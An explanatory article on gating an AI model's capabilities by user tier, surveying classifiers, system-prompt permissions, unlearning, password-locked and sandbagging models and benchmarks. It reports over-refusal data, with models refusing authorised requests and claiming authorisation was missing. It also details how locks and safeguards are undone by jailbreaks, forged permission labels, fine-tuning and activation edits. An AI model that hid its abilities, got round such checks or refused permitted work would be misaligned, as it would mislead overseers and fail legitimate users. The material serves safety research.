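# Can one AI model reliably withhold capabilities from some of its users?

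## What it means to withhold a capability inside one model

Capability gating means serving several groups of users from one AI model while letting only some of them use its strongest abilities. Suppose a virologist at a vaccine laboratory and an anonymous stranger both ask a chatbot which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses this question to show that the harm in a request can depend on who makes it and why, and very little on its wording. The knowledge is dual use because it helps with vaccine design but could also help someone alter a virus so that the immune system misses it. A developer may therefore want the same model to give the virologist a full answer and the stranger a less complete one.

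A capability tier is the set of abilities that a class of users may use. A gate is any mechanism that keeps users in a lower tier from using an ability the model has or could have. Leakage is whatever part of that ability those users can still obtain.

The cleanest way to build two tiers would be to train two models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) calls this the gold standard, since a model that was never trained on the dangerous texts can reveal little of what they contain. But every combination of permitted abilities then needs its own training run and its own deployment, which is too expensive at the scale of the leading models. This has led to interest in dividing a single model, and the best-known example is Anthropic's pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Offering everyone one cautious product would be simpler still, but it would also hold back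 the people who protect others. *Asymmetry by Design*, a proposal from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a range of policies for AI with cybersecurity skills, from actively promoting low-risk abilities to denying dangerous ones by default. All of them are meant to give defenders of computer systems an advantage over attackers.

### Weights, prompts and classifiers

A language model consists of weights, which are learned numbers, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn text into more text. During training, a computer has the model predict each next fragment of vast amounts of writing and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. Ordinary conversations afterwards don't change the weights. Two products with the same weights are the same model, even if they have different names.

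The prompt is the text that goes into the model. Part of it comes from the user, and another part, the system prompt, comes from the company that runs the service and contains standing instructions, for example on tone or topics to avoid. Neither part changes the model's weights, whereas fine-tuning changes them by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A few hundred examples can be enough to alter the model's behaviour.

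A classifier is a separate system that checks requests, answers or the model's internal activity and blocks what it flags as forbidden. The user then gets a refusal or an answer from a weaker fallback model.

### Where a gate can sit

The simplest way to withhold a capability is to state in the system prompt whether a user may have help with, say, finding flaws in software, and rely on the model to comply. Developers can also train the model to refuse certain requests, or to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. In both cases, the model keeps the ability. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) argues that such passwords are structurally weak because they are ordinary input, so an outsider can fine-tune the model to show the locked behaviour without learning the password.

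Classifiers run outside the model, so a developer can replace one quickly without changing the model's weights. But to keep it fast, the classifier is sometimes less capable than the model it guards, and Wybitul warns that attackers can exploit the difference.

A gate in the user's account can rely on evidence that is harder to invent, such as an identity document, an institutional affiliation or a biosafety certificate. Refusal training and classifiers infer the user's purpose mostly from text that the user supplied, and anyone can type that they work at a vaccine laboratory. Account checks are not enough on their own, because another part of the system must first recognise that a request concerns virology. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, separates these functions into system safeguards, which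 hold back harmful behaviour from people who already have access, and access safeguards, which keep people from reaching the system at all. It also includes maintenance safeguards, which keep the others effective as attacks change.

Some methods build the restriction into the model's weights. Unlearning trains a finished model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or skill. Other designs store each sensitive skill in a module that the developer can switch off. Still others make the skill available only to someone with a secret key, which rearranges part of the weights.

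### Hidden, removed or never stored

A model that answers no virology questions may lack the knowledge, or may hold it and fail to show it. From outside the two look alike. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer an exact definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The information is gone if the weights would look no different, apart from chance variation in training, had the true answer been the other year. In symbols, with θ for the weights after the original training, U for the unlearning procedure and Y for the answer:

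I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. When it is zero, even inspecting all the weights gives no information about the answer.

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights or only hides them. They applied unlearning to a collection of largely unrelated facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and then tested it on the remaining fifth. Because knowing one fact does little to help a model guess another, correct answers on that fifth must come mainly from what the weights still held. For knowledge from the model's original training, retraining recovered at least 88% of the earlier accuracy with every unlearning method they tried, so the methods had mostly hidden the facts rather than removed them.

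Another check is to examine the model's internal activity while it answers. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) train a probe, a simple readout, on this activity. If the model's own answers are no better than guessing but the probe still finds the right ones, the ability is masked. If the probe finds little, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the ability is gone. Deeb and Roger point to an unlearned model on which probes found little but jailbreaks (inputs or procedures that get a model to do what its safeguards should block) still worked.

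Keeping the dangerous texts out of the training data avoids the question, since the ability never enters the weights, but an outsider can still teach it to the model. Roland and colleagues test their method's robustness by fine-tuning on 512 passages, about half a million word fragments. They expect that much more fine-tuning would restore part of the skill, even in models that never saw the data. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute similarly concluded that data filtering in openly released protein models was effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. It therefore seems best to call an ability removed to the extent that restoring it takes as much effort as learning it from nothing.

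When one model serves two tiers of users, the developer cannot erase an ability entirely, because users in the upper tier, such as the virologist, still need it. The developer must instead hide the ability from the lower tier or keep it in a part of the model that can be removed.

### What the outsider has to work with

The same gate can be strong against one person and useless against another, depending on what that person can get at.

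| Access | What the outsider can do | Which gates can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Send requests to the developer's service and read the answers | All of them, in principle |
| A fine-tuning service | Also train a private copy on chosen examples, while the developer keeps the weights | Classifiers, account checks, and the absence of an ability from the weights; trained-in refusals and passwords may give way |
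| The full weights | Run, inspect and retrain the model on private machines | Only gates in the weights themselves |
| Someone else's credentials | Use the upper tier as its rightful user would | None between the tiers; the developer can only notice odd use and cancel the account |

Results vary widely within the prompts-only row. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk given shortly after the release of GPT-5, Davies, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, reported that bypassing the same model's safeguards took about 10 minutes in some areas of misuse and about 5 hours in a narrow part of biology where the developer had invested in protection. Davies saw far less progress on safeguards where attackers have direct access to the weights. Vanagas and colleagues assume that attackers have only prompt access, and concede that their restrictions do not withstand retraining.

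Stolen or borrowed credentials are a separate problem that better engineering of the model does not solve. Wybitul argues that identity checks force attackers to obtain real credentials, when clever prompting used to be enough. This improves security if credentials are hard to get, but it makes whoever issues and guards them the new weak point.

Calling a safeguard "reliable" means little without specifying the attacker's access and effort, and how much leakage is tolerable. The AI Security Institute asks developers to state which requirement a safeguard should meet, and recommends also stating which attackers they have in mind and what they assume. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example in which the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks on the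 attempt. Evidence that a safeguard stops this novice doesn't show whether it would stop a state laboratory.

### The share of the gap recovered

Gates of different kinds need a common measure of leakage. One convenient choice compares what outsiders managed to draw out of the lower tier with what each tier should be able to do:

share of the gap recovered = (score elicited from the lower tier − intended lower-tier score) / (upper-tier score − intended lower-tier score)

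Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it does not show by default, by prompting, fine-tuning or other means. The formula adapts the "performance gap recovered" from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which measures how much of a strong model's ability emerges when a weaker model supplies its training labels. The value is 0 if the outsider gained nothing beyond the intended tier and 1 if the gate made no difference in the end.

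In a hypothetical test of 100 hacking tasks, the upper tier solves 80 and the lower tier should solve 20. After a week of effort, an outsider gets the lower tier to solve 35. The share of the withheld capability recovered is (35 − 20) / (80 − 20), or 25%. If the outsider had reached 74, the share would be 90%.

Measured recovery depends heavily on the intended lower score. Blind guessing on four-choice questions already yields 25%, but Deeb and Roger's 88% is a ratio of two accuracies that doesn't subtract this baseline. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model scored 60% before unlearning and 52.8% after an attack. The ratio is 88%, but the share of the gap above guessing is 27.8 / 35, or about 79%. Figures from different papers can therefore differ even when the gates are the same. The comparison also requires equal effort on both models, so Deeb and Roger retrain the original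 model as well as the unlearned one. Otherwise, a general benefit from extra practice could be mistaken for recovered knowledge.

### One miss in a hundred

A gate that stops 99% of forbidden requests sounds strong, and for a single request it is. Let p be the miss rate, the chance that one attempt gets through. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

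1 − (1 − p)^n

If the miss rate p is 1%, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. If the miss rate is cut to 0.1%, the attacker can still reach the same odds with about ten times as many attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this relation in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using records of repeated jailbreak attempts against 159 harmful prompts. It held for each prompt separately, but the average over all prompts rose more slowly because some prompts had tiny success rates and stayed unsolved through a very large number of attempts. In a hypothetical case, half the tasks have a miss rate of 10% and the other half 0.01%. The average is about 5%, for which the formula predicts success on 99% of tasks after 100 tries. The true figure is about 50%, because the tries succeed on nearly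 all of the easy half and almost none of the hard half.

Small tests are a poor guide to such rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They give each query a probability p_i of causing a failure, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), and find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest p_i. By extrapolating from the worst queries in a sample of 900, they estimated the highest p_i among 90,000 queries to within a factor of ten in 86% of their misuse forecasts. Without such extrapolation, a test with no failures proves little, because zero failures in 1,000 independent trials is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of 0.3%.

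Real attempts are not independent, however, because earlier attempts can make later ones harder or easier. In the example of Clymer and colleagues, repeated suspicious requests lead to suspension and then a ban, identity checks make it hard to open a new account, and the developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on the jailbreaks that have been discovered. An attacker may therefore never reach a hundredth attempt. But attackers also learn from failures and share what works. A universal jailbreak unlocks most or all tasks in a forbidden area, so after one success the next hundred take little extra effort.

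Getting past the safeguards does not always lead to harm, because a dangerous project usually needs many correct answers, and one fragment may be useless or already in a textbook. Clymer and colleagues therefore grade each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's answer, and plot the requests fulfilled against the hours spent evading safeguards. An attacker gains nothing if evasion takes more time than the answers save. The number of answers needed to do harm differs by field, and a single working attack on widely used software might do damage by itself.

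### The price of strictness

A developer can lower the miss rate by making a gate stricter, but the gate will then also block more legitimate requests, which are called false positives. Because attackers are rare, even a low false positive rate produces many of them. If 100 of a million requests are malicious, and a classifier catches 99 of those while wrongly blocking 0.5% of the rest, it blocks about 5,000 legitimate requests, or about 98% of all the requests it blocks. The numbers of requests are invented, but 0.5% is roughly the rate of wrong refusals that Wybitul cites for one of Anthropic's classifier systems.

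Wybitul also estimates that a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries, and takes this as a sign that the burden is bearable. That may be true on average across all users, but the burden falls mostly on biologists, the people the upper tier is meant to serve.

Gates in the weights have a different drawback, because they make the model worse at permitted work. Vanagas and colleagues restricted a small model's abilities in hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking, then tested it on college biology, chemistry and computer science. On the questions reserved for the final test, each restriction lowered the score in these neighbouring subjects even when applied alone.

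## Permissions written in the system prompt

Writing user permissions into the system prompt takes minutes and avoids the loss of general ability that Vanagas and colleagues measured. But the model itself has to interpret those permissions and apply them to every request.

### A company assistant with two roles

Suppose a software company gives its employees an AI assistant. Under the system prompt, managers may see salary records and get help finding security flaws in software, but other staff may do neither. An employee asks the assistant whether the sales team costs more than it did last year.

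The model must first establish who is asking. It receives only text, so the person's role has to appear in the prompt, ideally inserted by the company's login system. Some systems leave it out. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) audited four related open-source programs that connect models to chat channels and tools. None of them gave the model a stable user identifier or a list of the user's permissions, though one kept such an identifier for other purposes.

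The model must then decide whether a rule about salary records covers a team total. The user doesn't mention salaries, but pay is probably most of what a sales team costs. If the team has only two members, either could use the total to work out the other's pay. The decision would be more complicated if the company also restricted managers to their own teams or made an exception for staff who run the payroll.

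Once the model has decided, its answer must match the decision. If it refuses but mentions in passing that costs rose by 12%, it has given the information away. It must also keep to its decision when the employee rephrases the question an hour later.

The rule about security flaws requires finer judgement, because some of the bugs that any programmer may need help with are also security flaws. The model has to decide which requests are ordinary debugging.

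### Ranking instructions by source

This assumes that the model gives the system prompt priority over the employee's wishes, which developers have to train it to do. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), an OpenAI paper, compares the models of the time to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, even one from an untrusted source. It proposes that when two instructions conflict, a model should follow the more privileged one.

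OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-3.5 on artificial conflicts between three levels of instruction, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They trained the model first on example answers, then adjusted it using human judgements of its own answers. The 2026 paper extends the approach to five levels and makes the training penalty depend on how serious a violation is.

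*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* reports that an earlier version put OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions and then the user's. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains OpenAI's October 2026 reorganisation of the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under this version, models should serve what people value within firm boundaries set by OpenAI, and instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. This suggests that the company assistant should follow the salary rule where it is clear and use judgement where it is not, as with the team total.

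Ranking instructions by source doesn't separate one user from another. Staff and managers both write in the part of the prompt reserved for users, so even a model that ranks instructions perfectly has to work out which of them is speaking. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem when they tested 26 models for *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. The interfaces had no separate roles for different end users, so the researchers had to put everyone's messages into a single user message and label each speaker in the text.

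### How often models apply permissions correctly

A model that enforces permissions can make two kinds of error, answering requests it should refuse and refusing requests it should answer. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (Klisura, Khoury and colleagues, 2025) tested for both with questions about 233 databases. Of its four roles, the top one could read everything, the next could read only some of the tables, another could read every table but only selected columns, and the lowest could read little beyond a few non-sensitive tables. For each question, the model had to write a database query if the role permitted it and refuse otherwise.

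The researchers compared a single model with a pair of models, one that wrote the query and another that checked it against the policy. The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini with short, medium and long policies, which averaged about 2,700, 8,000 and 22,700 characters.

| Policy length | Single model: forbidden requests allowed | Single model: permitted requests refused | With a checker: forbidden requests allowed | With a checker: permitted requests refused |
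|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 12.8% | 8% | 5.5% | 5% |
| Medium | 22.8% | 12% | 17.3% | 6% |
| Long | 19.2% | 31% | 33.0% | 3% |

The rates of wrong refusal here are calculated from the paper's recall scores. The paper labels these as scores for refusals, but they fit its leakage figures only if they are scores for permitted requests. On that reading, the checker improved results when policies were short but was far too lenient when they were long. GPT-4o-mini and the other three models in the study are small and old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. The effect of policy length is more likely to apply to current models, at least in part.

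Yang and colleagues included much newer models. In their test, the model controls access to confidential records, such as a salary database that an HR director may consult but an engineer may not. Some simulated users lie about their authority or use role-play to get around the rule. Each model receives a privacy score, which falls when it discloses restricted information, and a utility score, which falls when it fails an authorised user. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 on privacy but only 60.4 on utility, so a high privacy score on its own may only mean that a model refuses a lot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77.3 on privacy and 97.5 on utility. GLM-5.3, a model with openly released weights, did fairly well on both, scoring 98.1 on privacy and 92.9 on utility.

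Siu and colleagues designed their benchmark to rule out success of that kind. It consists of 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm with three levels of seniority, where, for example, only the head of strategy may open personnel files. The two scenarios in each pair contain the same request but differ in one fact about permission, so the model should act in one and decline in the other. A model that always agrees or always refuses scores zero.

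The test covered ten leading models from the spring of 2026. Without any information about permissions, the models passed 5.8% of pairs, which reflects only random variation in their output. When the prompt stated the permissions and the verified author of each document, they passed 49%, but they still carried out 14% of forbidden requests and failed to complete 37% of authorised ones. Some of the incomplete requests were due to the test's five-turn limit, but excluding them would raise the completion rate only to about 67%. Some models erred in opposite directions. GPT-5.4 and three others declined at least 98% of forbidden requests but completed no more than 61% of authorised ones, while Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but declined only 32% of forbidden ones.

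Rules become harder to apply when several are in force. Klisura and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini on OrgAccess, a set of synthetic workplace requests for which the model chooses between full access, partial access and rejection. They scored it with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses correct choices or makes wrong ones. Averaged over the three options, the score was 0.29 with one permission in force, 0.23 with three and 0.20 with five. Adding a checking step raised all of these scores, but the best was only 0.38.

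Newer models show a related weakness. In one part of the test by Siu and colleagues, the right answer depended only on who had written a document. Six of the ten models did worse, by up to 15.6 percentage points, when the prompt listed permissions as well as authors.

### Misreading, false claims and persuasion

These error rates combine failures with different causes, and the remedies differ too.

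A model may misread the rule. Klisura and colleagues describe a user who may see employees' names and departments but not their pay. When asked for average salaries, the model wrote a query that used the forbidden column. Another model, Mistral-7B, sometimes wrote that it was denying access and then produced the query anyway. Misreading can also make a model too strict. Siu and colleagues examined 500 cases in which models had failed to complete an authorised request. In 12%, the model claimed that some authorisation was missing when nothing in the prompt indicated this. In another 22%, it refused because the material seemed sensitive, without citing any permission.

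A model may instead understand the rule but accept a false claim about who is asking. In *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an unauthorised user told an AI system for screening job applicants to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist a candidate. When nothing in the prompt marked where the request came from, the models complied 65% of the time. When the researchers marked the user's input separately, the models were much more likely to comply with a request that carried an authorised user's identifier than with an ordinary one. Such labels are useful, but they are still text, and a model can mistake a fake label for a real one. Siu and colleagues planted false permissions and false author labels inside documents, and models acted on them in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, while DeepSeek V3.2 obeyed 9 of 15 false permissions. The role has to come from a source that the user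 cannot edit, such as a verified account, because better reading of the rule would not solve this problem.

Finally, a model may know both the rule and the role and still break the rule. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) measured how often 32 model configurations followed the system prompt when a user's request conflicted with it. On average, they obeyed restrictions on tool use in 71.0% of cases, but GPT-5.4 obeyed every one. The configurations obeyed a ban on one named tool more often (89.5%) than a ban on all tools (53.2%).

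The wording of the system prompt made a large difference. On a shared set of direct requests, average compliance with the rule rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override it. Prescribing the exact wording of the refusal lowered the score to 85.0%, but a refusal in the wrong words then counted as a failure, so the drop doesn't show that models broke the original rule more often.

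McCauley and colleagues tested single messages, but real users can keep pressing. When Yang and colleagues tested longer conversations, Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. The older Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell from 97 to 82 by the fifth round. These conversations mixed pressure with false claims, so the decline cannot be attributed to persuasion alone. It does show that a model that follows a rule in a single-message test may break it in a longer conversation.

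### Enforcing the rule outside the model

The company could also restrict access to salary records with an ordinary program that controls the database, instead of relying on the model. The company's login system would pass the employee's role to this program. If the employee is not a manager, the program would never send the records to the model, however the request is worded.

This can give a guarantee because a model's answer depends only on its weights, the prompt and chance. Let a be the answer, s the salary in question, x everything in the prompt and W the weights. If the salary has influenced neither the prompt nor the weights, then

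P(a | x, W, s) = P(a | x, W)

Once the prompt and the weights are fixed, the true salary has no effect on what the model writes. The model can still guess the salary from a job title, but no jailbreak can extract the actual figure, because a jailbreak changes the user's part of the prompt and the model has no access to the figure.

The same reasoning applies to actions. If the database program rejects salary queries from staff, it doesn't matter whether someone has persuaded the model to write one. Klisura and colleagues also used ordinary software to produce their answer key. It compared the tables and columns each question required with those the user's role allowed, a comparison the models often got wrong.

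Using software outside the model to block forbidden actions does not correct the model's excessive caution. Siu and colleagues calculated that blocking every forbidden action in their benchmark would raise the share of pairs passed only from 49% to 63%, because software cannot carry out an authorised action that the model never attempts.

The guarantee also depends on accurate records. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate between an assistant and a store of labelled documents that treats the assistant as untrusted. If someone labels a salary file as public, or the staff directory lists an engineer as a manager, the gate will enforce the wrong policy. A company with many documents might use a language model to label them, but the company would then have to trust that model.

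Some permissions are hard to reduce to a lookup. For example, an assistant may read an instruction in a memo to email a client list, and whether it should comply can depend on who wrote the memo. Siu and colleagues note that software can enforce such a rule only if it tracks which text led to which action, and the programs they audited don't track this.

### Why a skill in the weights is different

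The guarantee fails if the protected information is already in the weights, because removing a document from the prompt does not erase what the model learned from it earlier. A company might, for example, fine-tune its assistant on internal files that include the salary records. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, warn that such a model can leak confidential training data to unauthorised users. Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025), in *Permissioned LLMs*, argue that a company's access controls can break down completely when one fine-tuned model serves people with different privileges. For salaries, the company can avoid the problem by keeping the records out of training.

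It has no such option for the other half of its rule, on finding security flaws. The model learned that skill in training, and managers are supposed to use it. Software outside the model can deny staff the company's source code, its scanning tools and any way to run programs. This limits what staff can do, especially in an attack that takes many steps. But an employee can still paste code into the chat and ask what is wrong with it, and the model can answer without any tool or document.

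The company also can't switch off the relevant part of an ordinary model. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that restricted knowledge is nearly impossible to separate from shared general abilities without degrading the model. Software could block staff from the model altogether, but they would lose its help with everything else. To block only the requests that call for the withheld skill, something would have to judge which requests those are, and the database program avoided that kind of judgement.

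The system prompt can still forbid the skill. The closest thing McCauley and colleagues tested was a limit on topics and opinions, which models followed in 93.8% of cases on average. That may be enough to keep a shopping assistant on topic, but a model that fails on about 6% of simple requests would do little to stop someone who can keep trying.

*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026) controls which weights the model runs instead of relying on a permission in the prompt. Trusted software decides whether a request may use a separately trained set of private weights, and nothing in the user's text can change that decision. In 96 test events where access should have been denied, the model never ran the private weights. Huang and Singh claim only that these weights stay unused, because the public part of the model may already have the same skill.

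## Models trained to hide a skill unless given a password

Training a model to hide a skill unless given a password builds the restriction into its weights, whereas a system prompt can only tell the model to keep the skill from some users. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models as a research tool rather than a product in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Tests for dangerous abilities can miss a hidden one, and with an ordinary model, researchers don't know what the tests have missed. With a password-locked model, they can enter the password and measure the hidden skill.

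### How the lock works

The method needs a strong model that has the skill and a weak one that largely lacks it. Researchers collect answers from both to the same problems, then fine-tune the strong model on two kinds of example:

problem → weak model's answer

password + problem + password → strong model's answer

The finished model imitates the weak model by default, including its mistakes, and performs at close to full strength when the password appears. Greenblatt and colleagues put a wrong password into 80% of the examples with weak answers so that other odd text wouldn't unlock the model's full ability. The correct password was an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

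Researchers locked four skills behind a password in models with about 7 billion weights. They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions, as someone without the password might do to recover the skills.

| Skill | Model that held it | Model it imitated | Demonstrations that restored most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing programs | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | Often one |
| Solving maths problems | DeepSeek-Math 7B | Pythia 1B | Often one |
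| Explaining bugs in code | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Pythia 1B | A few, though a clear gap remained |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B | A few hundred |

Four demonstrations worked almost as well as 512, except on the exam questions. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a whole program or worked solution carries more information than a single-letter exam answer and is harder to memorise. The gap on bug explanations nearly closed when the strong model wrote the demonstrations.

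The quality of the demonstrations mattered. Training on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's own level but often left them far below their full ability, no matter how many solutions the researchers used. An outsider would therefore find it harder to unlock a skill that no person or model available to them can demonstrate.

### Unlocking one skill unlocked others

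Demonstrations from one area usually restored performance in other areas too. In maths, 512 examples from a single category worked about as well as examples from all categories. The effect varied by subject on the exam questions. It also carried over between programming and maths in a model trained to hide both skills.

Giving each area its own password did not prevent this. It also made the locks worse, since the models scored higher without the password and lower with it. If a provider wanted to grant skills one at a time, training the model on a permitted skill might unlock a forbidden one.

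Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. The model attempts problems, a grader marks each attempt, and training makes answers like the successful ones more likely. In one version they ran 50 rounds, generating 640 solutions in each and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the skill at programming and explaining bugs, but a full run used 32,000 graded attempts, whereas one or two demonstrations had often been enough. It did worse in maths because the locked model was imitating Pythia 1B, which is so bad at maths that there were hardly any correct answers to reinforce. Reinforcement learning recovered almost none of the skill when the model was locked to produce random text.

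This is a problem for anyone selling two tiers, because the lower tier has to do useful work, and this kind of training can build on each partly successful answer.

### Larger models and tougher locks

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise on a model ten times larger. Sandbagging is their term for a model concealing its true ability. They locked two copies of Llama 3.3 70B. One, code-named Cedar, imitated an 8-billion-weight model on most tasks. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises. A second team, which did not know which of five models had locks, tried examples in the prompt and sixteen system prompts. The results were erratic, and Cedar gained less from prompting than some unlocked models did.

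Fine-tuning on just one correct demonstration of the task, written by a stronger model, raised Cedar above its score with the password. A similar demonstration raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The share of the gap recovered, the measure used earlier, is therefore about 2.7. A value above 1 means that training did more than remove the lock, and some of the unlocked models also improved.

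Demonstrations from other tasks worked on Cedar but not on Oak. The spread that Greenblatt and colleagues saw may therefore require demonstrations from an area that is also locked. If so, a narrow lock would be less vulnerable to it.

Hofstätter and colleagues (*The Elicitation Game*, 2025) tried to make the lock harder to undo by adding circuit breaking, a retraining method that pushes a model's internal activity away from its original values. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, 2026) tested both kinds of lock on two versions of a Mistral model, a base version and an "instruct" version trained further to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without the password. Guessing would score about 25%.

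| Attempt to recover the skill | Password lock, base | Password lock, instruct | Circuit breaking, base | Circuit breaking, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Another prompting method | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training a small, selected part of the model | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

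Here prompting unlocked the plain password-locked models better than ordinary fine-tuning did, although the earlier work suggested the opposite. The question format may partly explain this, since Greenblatt and colleagues also needed hundreds of demonstrations for multiple-choice questions. Circuit breaking protected the base model from examples in the prompt, but not from another prompting method or from fine-tuning. A provider that tested this model only with five examples in the prompt would have greatly overestimated the lock's strength. Only the circuit-broken instruct model resisted all the methods reasonably well.

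People who hold the weights may not need to retrain the model to recover its hidden skills. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that changing a model's internal activity while it runs recovered these skills about as well as fine-tuning did in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) extends the result to four kinds of lock, including circuit breaking, in the cases where its theory predicted success.

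The most resistant model so far comes from Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They trained a 35-billion-weight model to look for security flaws in code and report only the kinds that a weaker reviewer would probably find anyway. They then compared it with reconstructions of earlier designs:

| Design | Resists prompting | Resists training |
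|---|---|---|
| Password lock | Partly | No |
| Small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and overrides its answer | Partly | Yes |
| New model, trained against attempts to undo its behaviour | Yes | Partly |

Before the last stage of the new model's preparation, even fine-tuning on unrelated material removed its restriction. That stage made the restriction partly resistant, but only a modest effort was made to remove it. Finke and colleagues trained the model directly on the task for only two steps, because they considered this a much stronger attack than the others. They do not claim that the model would withstand methods they did not try.

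### Whether artificial locks are a fair test

Locks built for research may be easier to remove than real restrictions. A password-locked model follows a simple rule, and its developers had usually trained it recently to excel at the hidden task, so the skill may be unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge both points. Taylor and colleagues likewise warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals.

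Greenblatt and colleagues tested one version of this objection, that fine-tuning adds only a superficial lock, which more fine-tuning can easily remove. They trained small models from scratch with the lock in place from the start, on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models with a lock added later, but still not much. The experiment shows that locks trained in from the start can also be weak, but the models had only 18 million weights, so it doesn't show how weak such locks would be in a modern system.

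The bias can also be in the opposite direction. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to imitate a weaker model, which may conceal a skill better than an accident of training would. By contrast, Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to make their models resist jailbreaks, and they note that a developer determined to hide a skill could add protection against fine-tuning.

The objection is weaker for capability gating than for safety audits. An auditor worries about abilities that nobody deliberately hid, whereas a provider's lock is artificial and made in much the same way as the locks in these studies. It is uncertain how much better a provider could do with more effort, but the 2026 results suggest some room for improvement.

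### SudoLM: a key to a body of knowledge

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the password to control access. In their example, licensed doctors can get medical answers that the model withholds from everyone else. The password is a string of ten random text fragments in the system prompt.

The model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one detailed and one a refusal. If the question concerns locked knowledge, the model learns to prefer the detailed answer when the key is present and the refusal when it is not, so users without the key get an open refusal instead of a poor answer. For all other questions, it learns to prefer the detailed answer.

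The researchers tried this on three Llama models with 7 to 13 billion weights. When the locked subject was medicine, the models answered fewer than 1% of locked questions without the key. In a finer-grained test, the researchers taught the models facts about 200 invented authors, then locked the facts about 20 of them. The reported F1 scores, between 97 and 99 out of 100, mostly reflect performance on open questions, which made up most of the test. Without the key, Llama 2 7B answered about 17% of the locked questions, Llama 3 8B about 11% and Llama 2 13B about 1%. These rates are calculated from the published scores, assuming the test included 3,600 open questions and 400 locked ones, with each locked question asked once with the key and once without it. That assumption reproduces the paper's accuracy figures.

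The lock reduced general ability only slightly. Llama 3's score on MMLU fell from 65.2% to 63.9% with the medical lock, compared with 64.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on medical data. When given the key, the locked model's medical answers were about as good as those of a model fine-tuned without a lock.

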